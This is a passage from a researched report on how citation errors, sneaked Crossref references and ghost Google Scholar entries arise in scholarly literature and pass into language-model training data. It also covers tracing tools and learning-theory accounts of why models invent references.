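Ten years earlier the same two researchers had reported much higher rates, 25.4% for all errors and 11.9% for major ones, in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015). The rates differ because the researchers divided by different totals, not because authors have become more careful. A paper cites the same reference 1.56 times on average. If a checker finds five errors in a paper with 20 references and 31 statements that cite them, the rate is 25% of references but only 16% of statements. Many of the older studies reported only the number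 of references, so for the update Baethge and Jergas estimated the number of statements. With this estimate, the overall rate for the 28 studies in the 2015 paper fell from 25.4% to 17.0%. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles*, had made a similar correction and arrived at 14.5%.

The error rate has not changed measurably since the 1980s. It varies widely between studies, and Baethge and Jergas calculate that a new study could find anything from 5% to 46%. Journals with a higher impact factor had slightly fewer errors, but the link was too weak to help a reader decide what to trust.

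The statements in these studies date from 1984 to 2022, so language models can't have caused the errors. Scholarly text already contained many miscitations when developers began to collect it. Most of them are probably harmless to a model, because its training text also includes the cited paper's abstract and correct citations of it. The risk is greater when many authors repeat the same misreading.

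### One claim traced through 242 papers

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced a claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, through every English-language paper in PubMed that discussed the claim. The claim is that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, the protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that this protein damages the fibres. Greenberg found 242 papers on whether β amyloid and two related molecules are abnormally present in the fibres. He recorded the relevant statements in each paper and which papers were cited to support them.

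Only ten of the relevant papers contained data on patients' muscle. Four, all from one laboratory, supported the claim, and the other six weakened or refuted it. Three of the six came from independent laboratories and covered 35 patients, of whom 28 had no affected fibres and seven had five or fewer, although a typical biopsy contains thousands of fibres. Two more came from the same laboratory as the supportive papers and showed that the related molecules also appear in other muscle diseases. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these data.

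Neglect was one cause of this imbalance and miscitation was another. One of the six papers had found no β amyloid in three of five patients, and only "a few fibres" with it in the other two. Three later papers cited it as confirmation of the claim. Over the next ten years, other authors cited those three papers, and still others cited them in turn, until 7,848 chains of supportive citations ran back to the original misreading. (That number sounds worse than it is. Chains multiply at every step, so a few hundred papers can contain thousands of them.)

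Some guesses were also later cited as facts. In one paper, the authors suggested that certain deposits "may represent early changes" of the disease. A later paper cited it to support the unqualified claim that the deposits come before the other damage. Of the 37 citations given for this idea, nine were to papers that did not discuss the order of events.

Most of the spread was through review articles. Four reviews by one research group, none containing new data, lie on 95% of citation chains. To test how much the choice of citations mattered, Greenberg simulated a literature in which every author who cited the supportive evidence also cited the contrary evidence available at the time. He then ranked the papers with a method like those search engines use to find authoritative web pages. Five of the six neglected papers became authorities, whereas none were authorities in the real literature.

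Greenberg also obtained nine successful grant proposals from the US National Institutes of Health and found the same distortions in eight of them.

Greenberg did not test whether the claim is true, and he classified most of the statements himself, with a colleague checking 17% of them. But the literature he describes would be hard for a language model to learn from, because at least 200 articles state the claim as likely or established and very few mention the evidence against it. Every title, author and year in the chain of citations could be correct, in which case correcting the indexes would not help.

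The best-known case of this kind, which did far more harm, is a five-sentence letter that the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed in 1980, reporting that few hospital inpatients became addicted to opioids. Becker notes in a *BMJ* editorial on the US opioid crisis that authors have cited the letter 608 times, mostly as evidence that addiction is rare in patients who are prescribed opioids. More recently, *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* applied the same kind of tracing to figures about irrigation, food and water that thousands of documents repeat.

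### References that the article does not contain

Publishers can also distort the literature by "sneaking" references into Crossref records. *Sneaked references* (Besançon, Cabanac and colleagues, 2023) describes an article that, in May 2022, had 107 citations but only 62 downloads after less than two months online. This mismatch exposed the practice. Google Scholar showed no citations. When the team opened the papers that supposedly cited the article, they didn't find the reference, which appeared only in the lists that the papers' publisher had sent to Crossref.

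The team then took 3,506 articles from three of that publisher's journals and compared the number of references on each article's web page with the number in its Crossref record. One article had seven references, but its Crossref record had 47. Dimensions, a commercial index that uses Crossref's data, listed 13, none of them among the original seven. Across the three journals, 230 records had too many references, 5,978 extra in total. One researcher gained 3,103 citations this way.

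The team calls that excess a lower bound on sneaked references, but it includes some innocent errors. One publisher's record listed the same 27 genuine references four times, and the method counts the 81 repeats as sneaked.

Besançon, Cabanac and colleagues (2025) describe a second, much larger case in *Detection of metadata manipulations*. They examined the *International Journal of Innovative Science and Research Technology* after a reader noticed an article with 237 citations three months after publication. This time they compared the references themselves. For each reference in the Crossref record, a program searched the article's PDF for the most similar passage and marked the reference as sneaked if the similarity was below 60 out of 100. A second program looked for extra entries after the last genuine reference, and its total differed from the first program's by less than 1%. The team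 found about 80,000 sneaked references in 2,782 records, all citing the same journal. One article received 6,059 of them, and OpenAlex showed it with about 1,800 citations. Crossref questioned the publisher, concluded that the manipulation was intentional, and began to revoke the publisher's membership.

Not every such case is fraud. A journal of laser dentistry sent Crossref 155 references for every article. The first few were the article's own and the rest were always the same, apparently because somebody kept pasting new lists over the start of an old one.

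Nobody knows how common sneaked references are across the literature. Besançon and colleagues tried the counting method on 47 million documents, and it flagged 4.2 million. But the software that reads reference lists from PDFs often misses entries, and some articles keep references in supplementary files, so the team could not tell which of the 4.2 million actually had sneaked references.

Unlike ghost references, sneaked references mostly point to real papers. They falsify the citing article's record but don't appear in its text, so a model that learned from the PDF would not be trained on them. A search tool that ranks papers by citation count, however, would rank the article with 1,800 citations higher.

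### An article that nobody wrote

Google Scholar may create a "[CITATION]" entry for a reference it cannot match. The entry has a title and usually authors and a year, which Google Scholar infers from the reference lists of other papers. It also has a citation count, but no abstract, because Google Scholar has not found the work itself. Tay thinks that Google Scholar creates an entry only after several papers contain the same reference.

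Many stubs stand for real works, including Tay's own blog posts, which scholars have cited. But nothing in a stub distinguishes a blog post or an old book from a mistake. As the website Information Matters points out, someone who searches for a nonexistent title therefore finds other people's citations of it, which look like confirmation. The entry can also spread beyond Google Scholar. According to Tay, some journal platforms link each reference to what looks like a library catalogue record, with an option to request the item.

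The ghost reference with 43 citations is one of these stubs. It is an article called "Education Governance and Datafication", attributed to Ben Williamson and Nelli Piattoeva, real researchers who have published together on closely related topics. Williamson never wrote it. According to Digital Humanities Now's *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (2026), he followed it through Google Scholar and found a growing number of papers that treat it as a real source.

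The origin of this reference is disputed. Some of the papers that cite it are dated before ChatGPT, so Tay suggests that somebody may have merged two real papers or misremembered one. Another researcher has traced it to generative AI. According to Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?*, he shows that it combines real authors, journals, dates and keywords, and concludes that such references are a predictable result of how models generate text. But people who merge two papers also produce a mixture of real parts, so the pattern alone can't settle the question.

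The 43 citations probably have several origins too. Tay lists people who found the stub, people who copied the reference from another paper, and chatbots that found it on a web page, as ChatGPT did when Tay asked it. Google Scholar may also have merged slightly different invented references into one entry. If so, each version has fewer than 43 copies, and a model would be less likely to memorise it.

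The dates matter most for the question of whether models learned ghost references from people. Copied misprints and miscitations were certainly in the literature before language models existed, so any developer who collected large amounts of scholarly text collected them too. This case is much weaker evidence that ghost references were also there, because Tay doubts the dates of the papers it rests on. Crossref records the day on which a publisher first registered each DOI, so if a paper dated 2019 has a DOI, readers can check whether it was registered then, although the publisher could have changed the paper's reference list later.

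## Tracing errors from scholarly sources into pretraining data

A misprint that dozens of authors copy reaches a language model only if a developer collects their papers and turns them into plain text. Some steps of that conversion remove errors and others add new ones. Most makers of commercial models don't describe these steps, but several groups have published their training text and how they prepared it.

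*Dolma* (2024) describes the pretraining data for the Allen Institute for AI's open OLMo models, which includes peS2o, a collection the institute derived from S2ORC. In Dolma 3, the next generation of that data, the institute replaced peS2o with a new crawl of PDFs (*Olmo 3*, 2025). Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) built a collection of openly licensed text, *The Common Pile v0.1*, and Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) built another, *Common Corpus*.

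### Getting the words off the page

For S2ORC, Lo and colleagues ran each PDF through GROBID, a program that separates a paper's title, authors, abstract, body text and reference list, and then splits each reference into title, authors, year and venue. It can misplace any of these boundaries. If GROBID misses the point where one entry in Oppdal and Feld's reference list ends, it may attach the next entry's title to the first work, creating a reference that no author wrote.

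Lo and colleagues quote two earlier tests of GROBID. One scored it on finding the citations in the text of 5,000 papers, and the other on parsing the reference lists of 9,500, where it was the best of ten tools. Its F1 score was 0.89 in both. F1 combines precision $P$, the share of extracted items that are right, with recall $R$, the share of the items on the page that the program finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

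If precision and recall are equal, a score of 0.89 means that about one extracted item in nine is wrong and that the program misses about one in nine. Lo and colleagues got similar scores on 200 of their own papers. Training on reference lists as running text avoids many of these errors, because a misplaced boundary between two fields doesn't change the order of the words.

Many papers on arXiv are available as LaTeX, the typesetting code their authors wrote them in. Lo and colleagues processed 1.5 million of these and call their detection of citations and references nearly perfect. They extracted titles and author names less accurately from LaTeX than from PDFs, because authors define these fields in many different ways, so they didn't use LaTeX for them.

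Dolma 3 skips the division into fields. The institute's crawler collected 238 million PDFs up to December 2024, and olmOCR, a language model that transcribes images of pages, turned them into text. When olmOCR fails on a page, a simpler program extracts the text instead, and the pipeline discards any document in which more than one page in 250 needs this. *Olmo 3* describes these steps without giving an error rate for titles or references. A model that transcribes by predicting text could replace a rare surname with a more common one, and the error would be hard to notice in the text.

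Cleaning can also falsify text. Langlais and colleagues correct badly scanned documents with a language model, which they acknowledge may rewrite the text on heavily damaged pages. They trained it mostly on old books, newspapers and government documents, so it probably changes few modern papers. A more worrying problem for references is that, to protect personal data, they replace phone numbers, email addresses and web addresses with "fictitious but realistic values". If the software treats DOI links like other web addresses, it gives real references false identifiers. The Dolma 3 pipeline removes web addresses, which loses information but doesn't create false identifiers.

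### Linking, filtering and removing duplicates

Lo and colleagues next tried to link each reference to a record in S2ORC by comparing titles. The software linked 19.3 of the 27.6 references in the average PDF. The rest include real works outside the collection, references that GROBID had garbled, and any ghost references, and the software can't distinguish between them.

The team checked 500 of the links by hand and found that titles agreed in nearly every case and authors in 96%. False links like the one from the rye reference to the barley paper are therefore rare, although the matching rule permits them. Links also matter less for pretraining than for search tools, since a model trained on a paper's text isn't trained on its links.

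S2ORC groups copies of a paper into a cluster and chooses one title and one set of authors for the cluster. In a check of 500 clusters, the chosen title matched the one printed in the PDF 93% of the time, and the authors matched 89% of the time. A developer who puts the title from the record above the text from the PDF would therefore sometimes attach the wrong title.

Filters remove records with very little text. Lo and colleagues discarded 95.5 million clusters, 80.0 million of them because they had fewer than 100 characters of text and 15.2 million because they weren't in English. The length filter would remove a record containing only "We use cookies to improve your experience", which has 41 characters, but it would keep an abstract that breaks off after 184 characters, like one that Kim, Holst and Ginis found in OpenAlex.

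Kandpal and colleagues use peS2o's filter for garbled scans. It scores each document by how common its words are in a very large sample of English, and drops documents with extremely low scores. This removes pages full of non-words such as "tbe" and "wliich". But the filter scores each word separately, so it can't detect a wrong year or a meaningless phrase made of real words.

Before using peS2o, the Allen Institute only checked the language again and dropped documents in which the same piece of text repeated more than 100 times. *Dolma* includes a standard dataset questionnaire, where the answer about known errors is "Not that we are aware of", apart from some web pages that may have failed to download. That answer leaves out GROBID's errors, which Lo and colleagues had already measured.

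Duplicate removal does little to remove copied references. Kandpal and colleagues treat two documents as duplicates if they share more than 90% of their 20-token runs (a token is a word or part of a word), and the Dolma 3 pipeline looks for documents that are at least 75% similar. Twenty papers that cite the barley article with page 1413 share only that line, so all of them stay in the data. However, a corrected version of an article may be similar enough to the original to count as a duplicate, and neither description includes a rule for keeping the corrected version.

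The institute also removed repeated paragraphs from the web pages in Dolma. Where a page puts each reference on its own line, this could delete all but one of a reference's identical copies, whether it is right or wrong. A correct reference, such as the one to Kosterlitz and Thouless, appears far more often than its misprints, and removing copies would narrow that gap. It wouldn't close the gap, because journals format references differently and each format would leave its own copy.

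After removing duplicates, developers repeat the text they rate most highly. Kandpal and colleagues trained one model on some sources as many as 16 times, and the pipeline in *Olmo 3* repeats the best-rated web pages up to seven times. The rating software scores pages by their resemblance to chosen examples of good text and doesn't check facts. A model may therefore train several times on a false reference that appears in only one document.

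### What ends up in each collection

| Collection | Source of the papers' text | Source of abstracts | Reference lists | Filter for retracted papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2ORC | PDFs read by GROBID, LaTeX from arXiv | Publishers' records for 90% of papers | Kept as separate entries | None listed |
| peS2o | S2ORC | PDFs and records, division not stated | Not stated in *Dolma* | None listed |
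| Dolma 3 | PDFs read by olmOCR, LaTeX from arXiv | The papers themselves | No removal described | None listed |
| Common Pile | Part of peS2o, LaTeX from arXiv, PubMed Central | Records, for all arXiv papers | Not a target of the general filters | None listed |
| Common Corpus | Mostly PDFs found through OpenAlex | The papers themselves | No removal described | None listed |

In Dolma 3 and Common Corpus, a paper's title, authors and abstract come from the paper itself, so a wrong field in Crossref or OpenAlex can't enter the data this way. Langlais and colleagues used OpenAlex to choose papers with open licences, so an error in the licence field could add or exclude a paper but not change its text. Kandpal and colleagues rejected OpenAlex as a source because they didn't trust its licence data.

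Bibliographic records can still enter through web pages. By amount of text, the second and third largest web domains in Dolma are nature.com and frontiersin.org, both owned by journal publishers. Langlais and colleagues note that general web crawls tend to collect the page with a paper's abstract instead of its PDF.

Reference lists bring in errors much more directly. A collection that keeps them also keeps the authors' misprints and ghost references, and miscitations come in with the body text. The newest collections were also completed after chatbots came into use. The Dolma 3 crawl ran until two years after the release of ChatGPT, and Kandpal and colleagues gathered their text in late 2024. They avoided datasets written by language models, but their collection could still include papers whose authors took a reference from a chatbot.

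If the *Journal of Shore Agriculture* retracted the barley article in 2022, an unmarked copy on a university website could still have entered Dolma 3.

### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

The best-documented extraction error in language models is the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy." Scanning electron microscopy is a standard laboratory method, but there is no vegetative kind. In November 2022, a Russian chemist using a pseudonym pointed out the phrase in a paper on wastewater, according to the news site Retraction Watch. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for fraudulent papers, searched Google Scholar and found the phrase in several more papers, most of them with authors from Iran.

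Magazinov suspected that the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" came from a two-column article from 1959. "Vegetative" is in the left column directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right, so software that reads straight across the page joins them. In *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025) traced the phrase to two papers from the 1950s, both in *Bacteriological Reviews*.

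They then gave language models snippets of the old papers to continue. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, consistently produced the nonsense phrase, but the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The much newer GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still produced it. In the example Snoswell and colleagues published, from a version of GPT-3.5, the 17 most likely continuations all gave the phrase.

This shows that several models produce the phrase when given text from the old papers. How the phrase got into the models and what role they played in spreading it are matters of inference.

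The old scans are a plausible origin, but GPT-3 could also have learned the phrase from two Iranian papers, or from both sources. The Iranian papers used it in English captions and abstracts in 2017 and 2019, before GPT-3 existed. Snoswell and colleagues attribute this to a translation error, because the Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot. Readers had already suggested this in comments under the Retraction Watch article. The test used text from the scanned papers, which favours the scans as the source, but a model that had learned the phrase elsewhere might also use it there.

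The date is uncertain too, because GPT-3 is more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2 and also had different training data. Even if the phrase was in GPT-2's training text, the model may have been too small to memorise something so rare.

Snoswell and colleagues name Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, as the phrase's most likely route into training data. They inferred this by comparing developers' disclosures about different models' training data, and they don't report finding the phrase in the archive itself, which holds millions of gigabytes. They could make the comparison only because OpenAI had named Common Crawl as a source for GPT-3, according to Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real*. Baack's *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* reports that more than 80% of GPT-3's tokens came from Common Crawl. With a share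 that large, Common Crawl would be the best guess for the source of almost any phrase the model had learned.

Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing "vegetative electron microscopy" by April 2025. Snoswell and colleagues observe that the phrase became more common in the 2020s, which fits the spread of chatbots. But later researchers could also have made the same translation error or copied from one another. In one case the publisher MDPI corrected the phrase to "scanning electron microscopy", which suggests that the authors had meant the real method. Springer Nature retracted the wastewater paper in 2024 over several concerns, including its peer review. Elsevier first defended the wording in one of its journals as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures" and later issued a correction. Nobody has shown that a chatbot wrote the phrase in any particular paper, so Freethink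 was too generous in saying that the tests "seemingly" proved Magazinov's theory.

The tests also used the prompt most likely to elicit the error, the text in which it arose. A student who asks a chatbot how to photograph bacteria gives it no such cue, and the training text contains far more mentions of scanning electron microscopy. The same would probably hold for ghost references, which a model might complete when given the first half but never cite unprompted. Training experiments would be needed to find how many copies of an error it takes to change a model's answers.

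### Searching the training text directly

When a developer publishes the training text, researchers can search it for the source of an answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does this for the Allen Institute's OLMo models. For the largest model, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the pretraining text includes peS2o, arXiv papers and Wikipedia.

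The tool relies on a list of every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the words that begin there. It can look up a phrase in this list much as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary, without going through the whole text. It processes an answer as follows:

1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the training text. A stretch can't continue past a full stop or a line break.
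2. It multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps the stretches with the lowest products, which are the longest and most unusual. It keeps one for every 20 tokens, or 23 for an average answer of 458 tokens.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch, chosen at random if there are more.
4. It ranks the documents by how closely their wording matches the question and answer together.

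All this takes about four and a half seconds for an average answer.

Suppose an OLMo model cites "Salt Tolerance in Coastal Rye after Repeated Flooding". If that title was in the training text, the tool could find all of it. If the model had adapted the barley title, the tool would find only "Salt Tolerance in Coastal" and "after Repeated Flooding", perhaps both in the barley article. Because the search covers everything the model was trained on, finding no complete match would rule out word-for-word copying of the title, which a Google Scholar search can't do. Tay's proposed test of ghost references from before the chatbot era would be feasible with OLMo.

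References are hard for OLMoTrace to trace, however, because initials and full stops divide them into short pieces. A model could copy a reference in full and the tool would still show several separate matches. Changes of format also hide the source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test on computer code in which the researchers had renamed the variables. On excerpts longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points below a rival method, on a 100-point scale that rewards ranking the true source first. It did better than the rival on excerpts of seven tokens, which rarely contained a renamed variable. A reference learned in one citation style and reproduced in another would probably cause similar trouble.

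A match doesn't show where the model learned something. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat matching documents as the cause of an answer, or as evidence that it is true. The model may have learned the same fact from a paraphrase, which the tool can't find. Other methods estimate how much each training document influenced an answer, but they need too much computation to run on trillions of tokens.

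Outsiders can't search the training text of the leading closed models in this way, including those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, because their developers don't publish it. Knowing that a developer uses Common Crawl isn't enough, since developers filter it first and, as Baack notes, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta also run their own crawlers. Outsiders can still test how a closed model completes a text, as Snoswell and colleagues did, but this works only for errors that someone already suspects.

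## What learning theory predicts about references

Outsiders can't search a closed model's training text, but they can work out which mistakes training should cause. Learning theory, the mathematics of what a program can infer from examples, gives reason to expect mistakes about facts that appear only once in that text, even if every record in every index were correct.

### The singleton bound

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) make the model's task easier than it is in practice. Every document contains at most one fact, all the facts are true, the world never changes, and nobody asks the model a misleading question. The facts are also arbitrary, meaning that the model can't work out one from the others. A model can learn how to compare numbers, so the fact that 572 is less than 120,523 isn't arbitrary. What somebody ate for lunch last Tuesday is arbitrary,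 and so is a reference, since no rule would tell a model that Oppdal and Feld wrote about barley.

Kalai and Vempala's result concerns calibrated models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecast is 30%. For a language model, they group the statements that the model produces equally often, and call the model calibrated if the statements in each group are, on average, as common in real text as in the model's output. This is a weak requirement, since a model that produced every conceivable statement equally often would meet it.

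A singleton is a fact that appears exactly once in the training text. If the text contains $n$ mentions of facts and $s$ singletons, then with a probability of at least 99%

$$H \geq \frac{s}{n} - M - \frac{300F}{W} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $H$ is the share of the model's statements that are false, $M$ measures how far the model is from calibration, and $F$ and $W$ are the numbers of true facts and of plausible falsehoods. For references $F/W$ is almost zero, because there are vastly more plausible false references than real papers. The last term shrinks as the text grows. So a calibrated model should hallucinate at a rate of at least about $s/n$, the singleton share.

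Singletons matter because of an idea of Alan Turing's that I. J. Good published in 1953. It estimates the chance that the next paper mentioned is one you have never seen. If you remove one of your existing mentions at random, its paper will be missing from the rest only if it was a singleton, so the share of mentions that are singletons estimates that chance. A calibrated model has to leave about that much probability for papers outside its training text. But it can't tell which unseen references are real, and because false ones far outnumber real ones, nearly all the unseen references it produces are false.

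The singletons are therefore not the papers that the model gets wrong. To show that nobody could prove a much higher bound, Kalai and Vempala describe a model that memorises every fact in its training text, including the singletons, and picks unseen statements at random the rest of the time. This model is nearly calibrated, and its hallucination rate is no higher than the singleton share.

### 400 papers mentioned once

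Suppose the training text mentions 1,000 papers on coastal crops, 400 of them only once. The singleton share used to predict false references is those 400 papers' share of all mentions, not their 40% share of the papers. If the other 600 papers have ten mentions each, there are 6,400 mentions, and the singleton share is 400/6,400, or 6.25%. If they have only two each, it is 25%.

A calibrated model should invent about one reference in 16. The bound doesn't guarantee this for such a small field, because it subtracts $7/\sqrt{6400}$, or 8.75%, which is more than the singleton share. With 100 times as many papers and mentions in the same proportions, the subtracted term falls to 0.9%, and a perfectly calibrated model would almost certainly get at least 5.4% of its references wrong.

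All 6,400 mentions in this example are correct, so there are no records to repair. More text about the obscure papers would help, since a second mention of each would reduce the singleton share to zero.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on very simple models that predict each item only from the one before it. They trained the models on 10,000 film records with six fields (actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year), a structure much like that of a reference. As the singleton share rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records in the output rose from about 0% to about 50%. The models became less calibrated as singletons increased, which probably kept the share of false records from rising further.

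Miao and Kearns then repeated a small part of the training examples, in some cases only 5%, and cut hallucination by up to 40%. The repetition made the models less calibrated by concentrating their output on well-learned facts. Miao and Kearns take the reduction in hallucination as a reason not to remove every duplicate from training text. But a developer who repeats records without checking them would also reinforce the wrong ones.

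### Are references singletons?

Kalai and Vempala doubt that their own bound explains invented references. Authors and publishers want people to notice their papers, so even a paper that nobody cites usually appears on its authors' CVs, on university web pages and in several indexes. Apart from very recent papers, few should appear only once in the training data. They conclude that models don't have to make up titles for statistical reasons, and suspect that the cause is limited capacity, because a model has to store a great deal besides references.

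This remark depends on what counts as one fact. A paper's title may appear ten times and its page numbers only once. Copies also count only if they remain after filtering and the removal of duplicates. The papers with the worst index records probably have fewer copies to begin with. Singletons are therefore more likely to explain a wrong page number, or a made-up paper in a neglected field, than a wrong title for a famous article.

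*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) formalises the capacity explanation. It compares a model that memorises random facts to a Bloom filter, a compact substitute for a list that saves memory but sometimes accepts items that were never on the list. In the paper's idealised setting, a model with limited memory does best if it is confident in some falsehoods, rather than forgetting facts or abstaining. This holds even with perfect training data, so a model might invent references even if every paper had several correct mentions.

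### Two citations with the wrong year

Now suppose that 50 later papers cite the barley article, and two of them give the year as 2016 instead of 2019. Pretraining adjusts a model to make its training text as probable as possible. If $q$ is the probability that the model gives to 2019, training on these references minimises

$$-48 \ln q - 2 \ln(1-q)$$

The minimum is at $q = 48/50 = 0.96$, so a model that fits the text perfectly will give the wrong year 4% of the time.

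Calibration alone doesn't imply the 4% figure, which requires a model that matches the text. A model that gave each year half the time would also be calibrated, because calibration is judged over all statements given the same probability, and the real frequencies of these two, 96% and 4%, average 50%.

The error rate also depends on how the chatbot chooses its words. If it always picks the most likely one, it will never say 2016. Developers can also choose a setting in between, such as one that squares the odds. That turns 24 to 1 into 576 to 1, and the error rate falls to about 0.2%. But favouring the most likely answer raises the error rate when most of the papers have the error. If 30 of the 50 papers had the wrong year, a chatbot that always picked the most likely word would always give the wrong year.

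Correcting the two references would remove this error entirely, whereas the model in the coastal-crops example invents references after training on correct text. Only the wrong-year example depends on metadata errors. (In real text, errors can also add to the singleton count, because a misprint that nobody copies is a statement that appears once.)

Under the theory, "2016" is not a hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that a fact in Kalai and Vempala's framework is any statement that the source of the training text can contain. A copied misprint is therefore a fact, and so is a ghost reference with 43 citations. Someone checking a model's references against real papers would count these errors in addition to those the bound covers.

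### From judging to generating

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derive the singleton result from the more general result that writing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. They consider a set of statements, half of them valid ones from the training text and half plausible falsehoods chosen at random. They use a language model to judge these statements by accepting any that the model would produce with a probability above $1/E$, where $E$ is the number of plausible falsehoods.

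The judge can make two kinds of mistake:

- It accepts a falsehood. The model then produces that falsehood with a probability above $1/E$, which adds directly to its errors.
- It rejects a valid statement. Real text contains statements that the judge rejects, so a calibrated model must produce rejected statements about as often. Few rejected statements are valid, and each of those has a probability of at most $1/E$, so most of what the model produces here is false.

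Adding these up gives

$$\text{error rate of the model} \geq 2 \times \text{error rate of the judge} - \frac{V}{E} - \delta$$

where $V$ is the number of valid statements and $\delta$ is a measure of miscalibration. The factor of 2 arises because each kind of statement makes up only half of the pile. Kalai and colleagues also show why $\delta$ should be small after pretraining. If scaling the probabilities of all accepted statements up or down would improve the model's predictions, training would already have done it.

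For arbitrary facts, the judge can only guess about unseen statements, which gives the singleton bound. This version allows for questions and for the answer "I don't know", but it needs more data. In the coastal-crops example, it would guarantee errors only above about four million mentions.

Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation. The chatbots did not search the web, and each gave a different title. None of the titles or years they gave was correct. The different wrong answers look more like guesses than copies of one widespread error, though the chatbots may also have been trained on different text.

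All of these theorems assume error-free training text. Kalai and colleagues list "garbage in, garbage out" among the causes of hallucination, but they don't treat it formally because they consider the mechanism self-evident. They expect real text, which contains errors, to produce more false output than error-free text would. That seems right, but the theorems can't show whether the extra errors are a tenth of the total or most of it.

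### Why chatbots guess

A model that doesn't know a reference could say so instead of making one up. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests developers use to compare models. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 10% sure of a year scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and zero by abstaining, so guessing always scores better. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined give no credit for abstaining. The tenth may score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains made-up details.

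They propose that each question should state how confident the model must be to answer. If the threshold is $t$, a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. At 90% the penalty is nine points, so a model that is 80% sure would lose a point on average by answering. (They give the penalty at 75% as two, although their formula makes it three. Anyone training a model on the paper would feed it that mistake too.)

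Their argument shows that such tests reward guessing, but not how many invented references result. Measuring that would require tuning the same model under both kinds of scoring. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* also lists several studies in which later tuning reduced hallucination, while *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) says researchers still debate how tuning a model on human preferences affects hallucination. Tuning also makes the predictions from calibration less reliable. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after later tuning, so a chatbot might give the wrong year for the barley article much more or less than 4% of the time.

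### Objections and omissions

Some researchers think that no training could prevent hallucination. *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025) attributes it to the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, and cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that a language model can't learn every computable function. Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have had no tuning after pretraining. A program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database and says "I don't know" to all others would never hallucinate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* also argues that models can abstain when uncertain. The proof about computable functions has little bearing on references, because there are finitely many papers and a program can look them up.

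Still, a program limited to a database would make a poor chatbot. Das and Srivastava show that giving up calibration is not enough to avoid false statements. If at most $K$ statements are true and all $U$ unseen ones are equally likely to be among them, any given unseen statement is true with a probability of at most $K/U$, which is tiny. A model that ever produces unseen statements will therefore almost certainly produce false ones. Restricting a model to statements it has seen is a serious limitation for most writing, where people want new sentences, but a minor one for references, since nobody wants an invented one. Systems that let the model cite only by stored identifier already impose this restriction.

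The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true fits references badly. If a journal publishes one volume a year, a model can work out the volume from the year, so it should get volumes right more often than page numbers. Kalai and Vempala concede that their assumptions may fail for facts that are partly systematic. The theory also leaves out partial knowledge. It counts a reference to the barley article with one wrong digit as an error, just like a reference to the nonexistent rye paper, although the model has clearly learned more about the barley article. Real recall seems to improve gradually, as Niimi (2025) found in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* by comparing GPT-4.1's references with the papers' citation counts.

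Kalai and Vempala's reasoning suggests that retrieval should help, even from a database built only from the training text, because a model of limited size can't store everything it was trained on. Kalai and colleagues add that when a search finds nothing useful, the usual scoring still rewards guessing. Neither analysis covers a search that returns a false record. A model that abstains whenever it is uncertain could still repeat that record, because nothing in the retrieved document marks it as doubtful.

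## Training experiments with false, conflicting and low-quality text

To find out how many of a model's mistakes come from errors in its training text, researchers have to change the text, train a model on it, and compare its answers with those of a model trained on the unchanged text. Theorems can't show this, and neither can finding the same error in the text and in an answer, because the model might have made that mistake anyway. Most of these experiments use biographies of invented people, whose details no model can already know.

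### Mistakes after error-free training

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a model with 44 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on such biographies. Each person has a birth date, a birthplace, a university and three other details, described in many different wordings, and no biography contradicts another.

The model first learned which values were common, such as frequently mentioned universities. Progress then stalled, for longer when there were more people in the training text. After the stall, the model started to recall individuals, and at the same time began to give confident, wrong details for people who weren't in its training text.

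A model can invent details even when its training text has no errors to copy. Before it can recall individual papers, a model trained on crop science would have learned the field's common surnames and journals but nothing about Oppdal and Feld, so it could produce a plausible false reference. An experiment with false text therefore has to count only the mistakes beyond those made by a model trained on accurate text.

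Zucchet and colleagues also found that training the finished model on information about new people quickly damaged what it had learned about the old ones. Several of the experiments below train a finished model on additional text, because that takes much less computation than training a new one, and their results may not hold for pretraining.

### Text that crowds out facts

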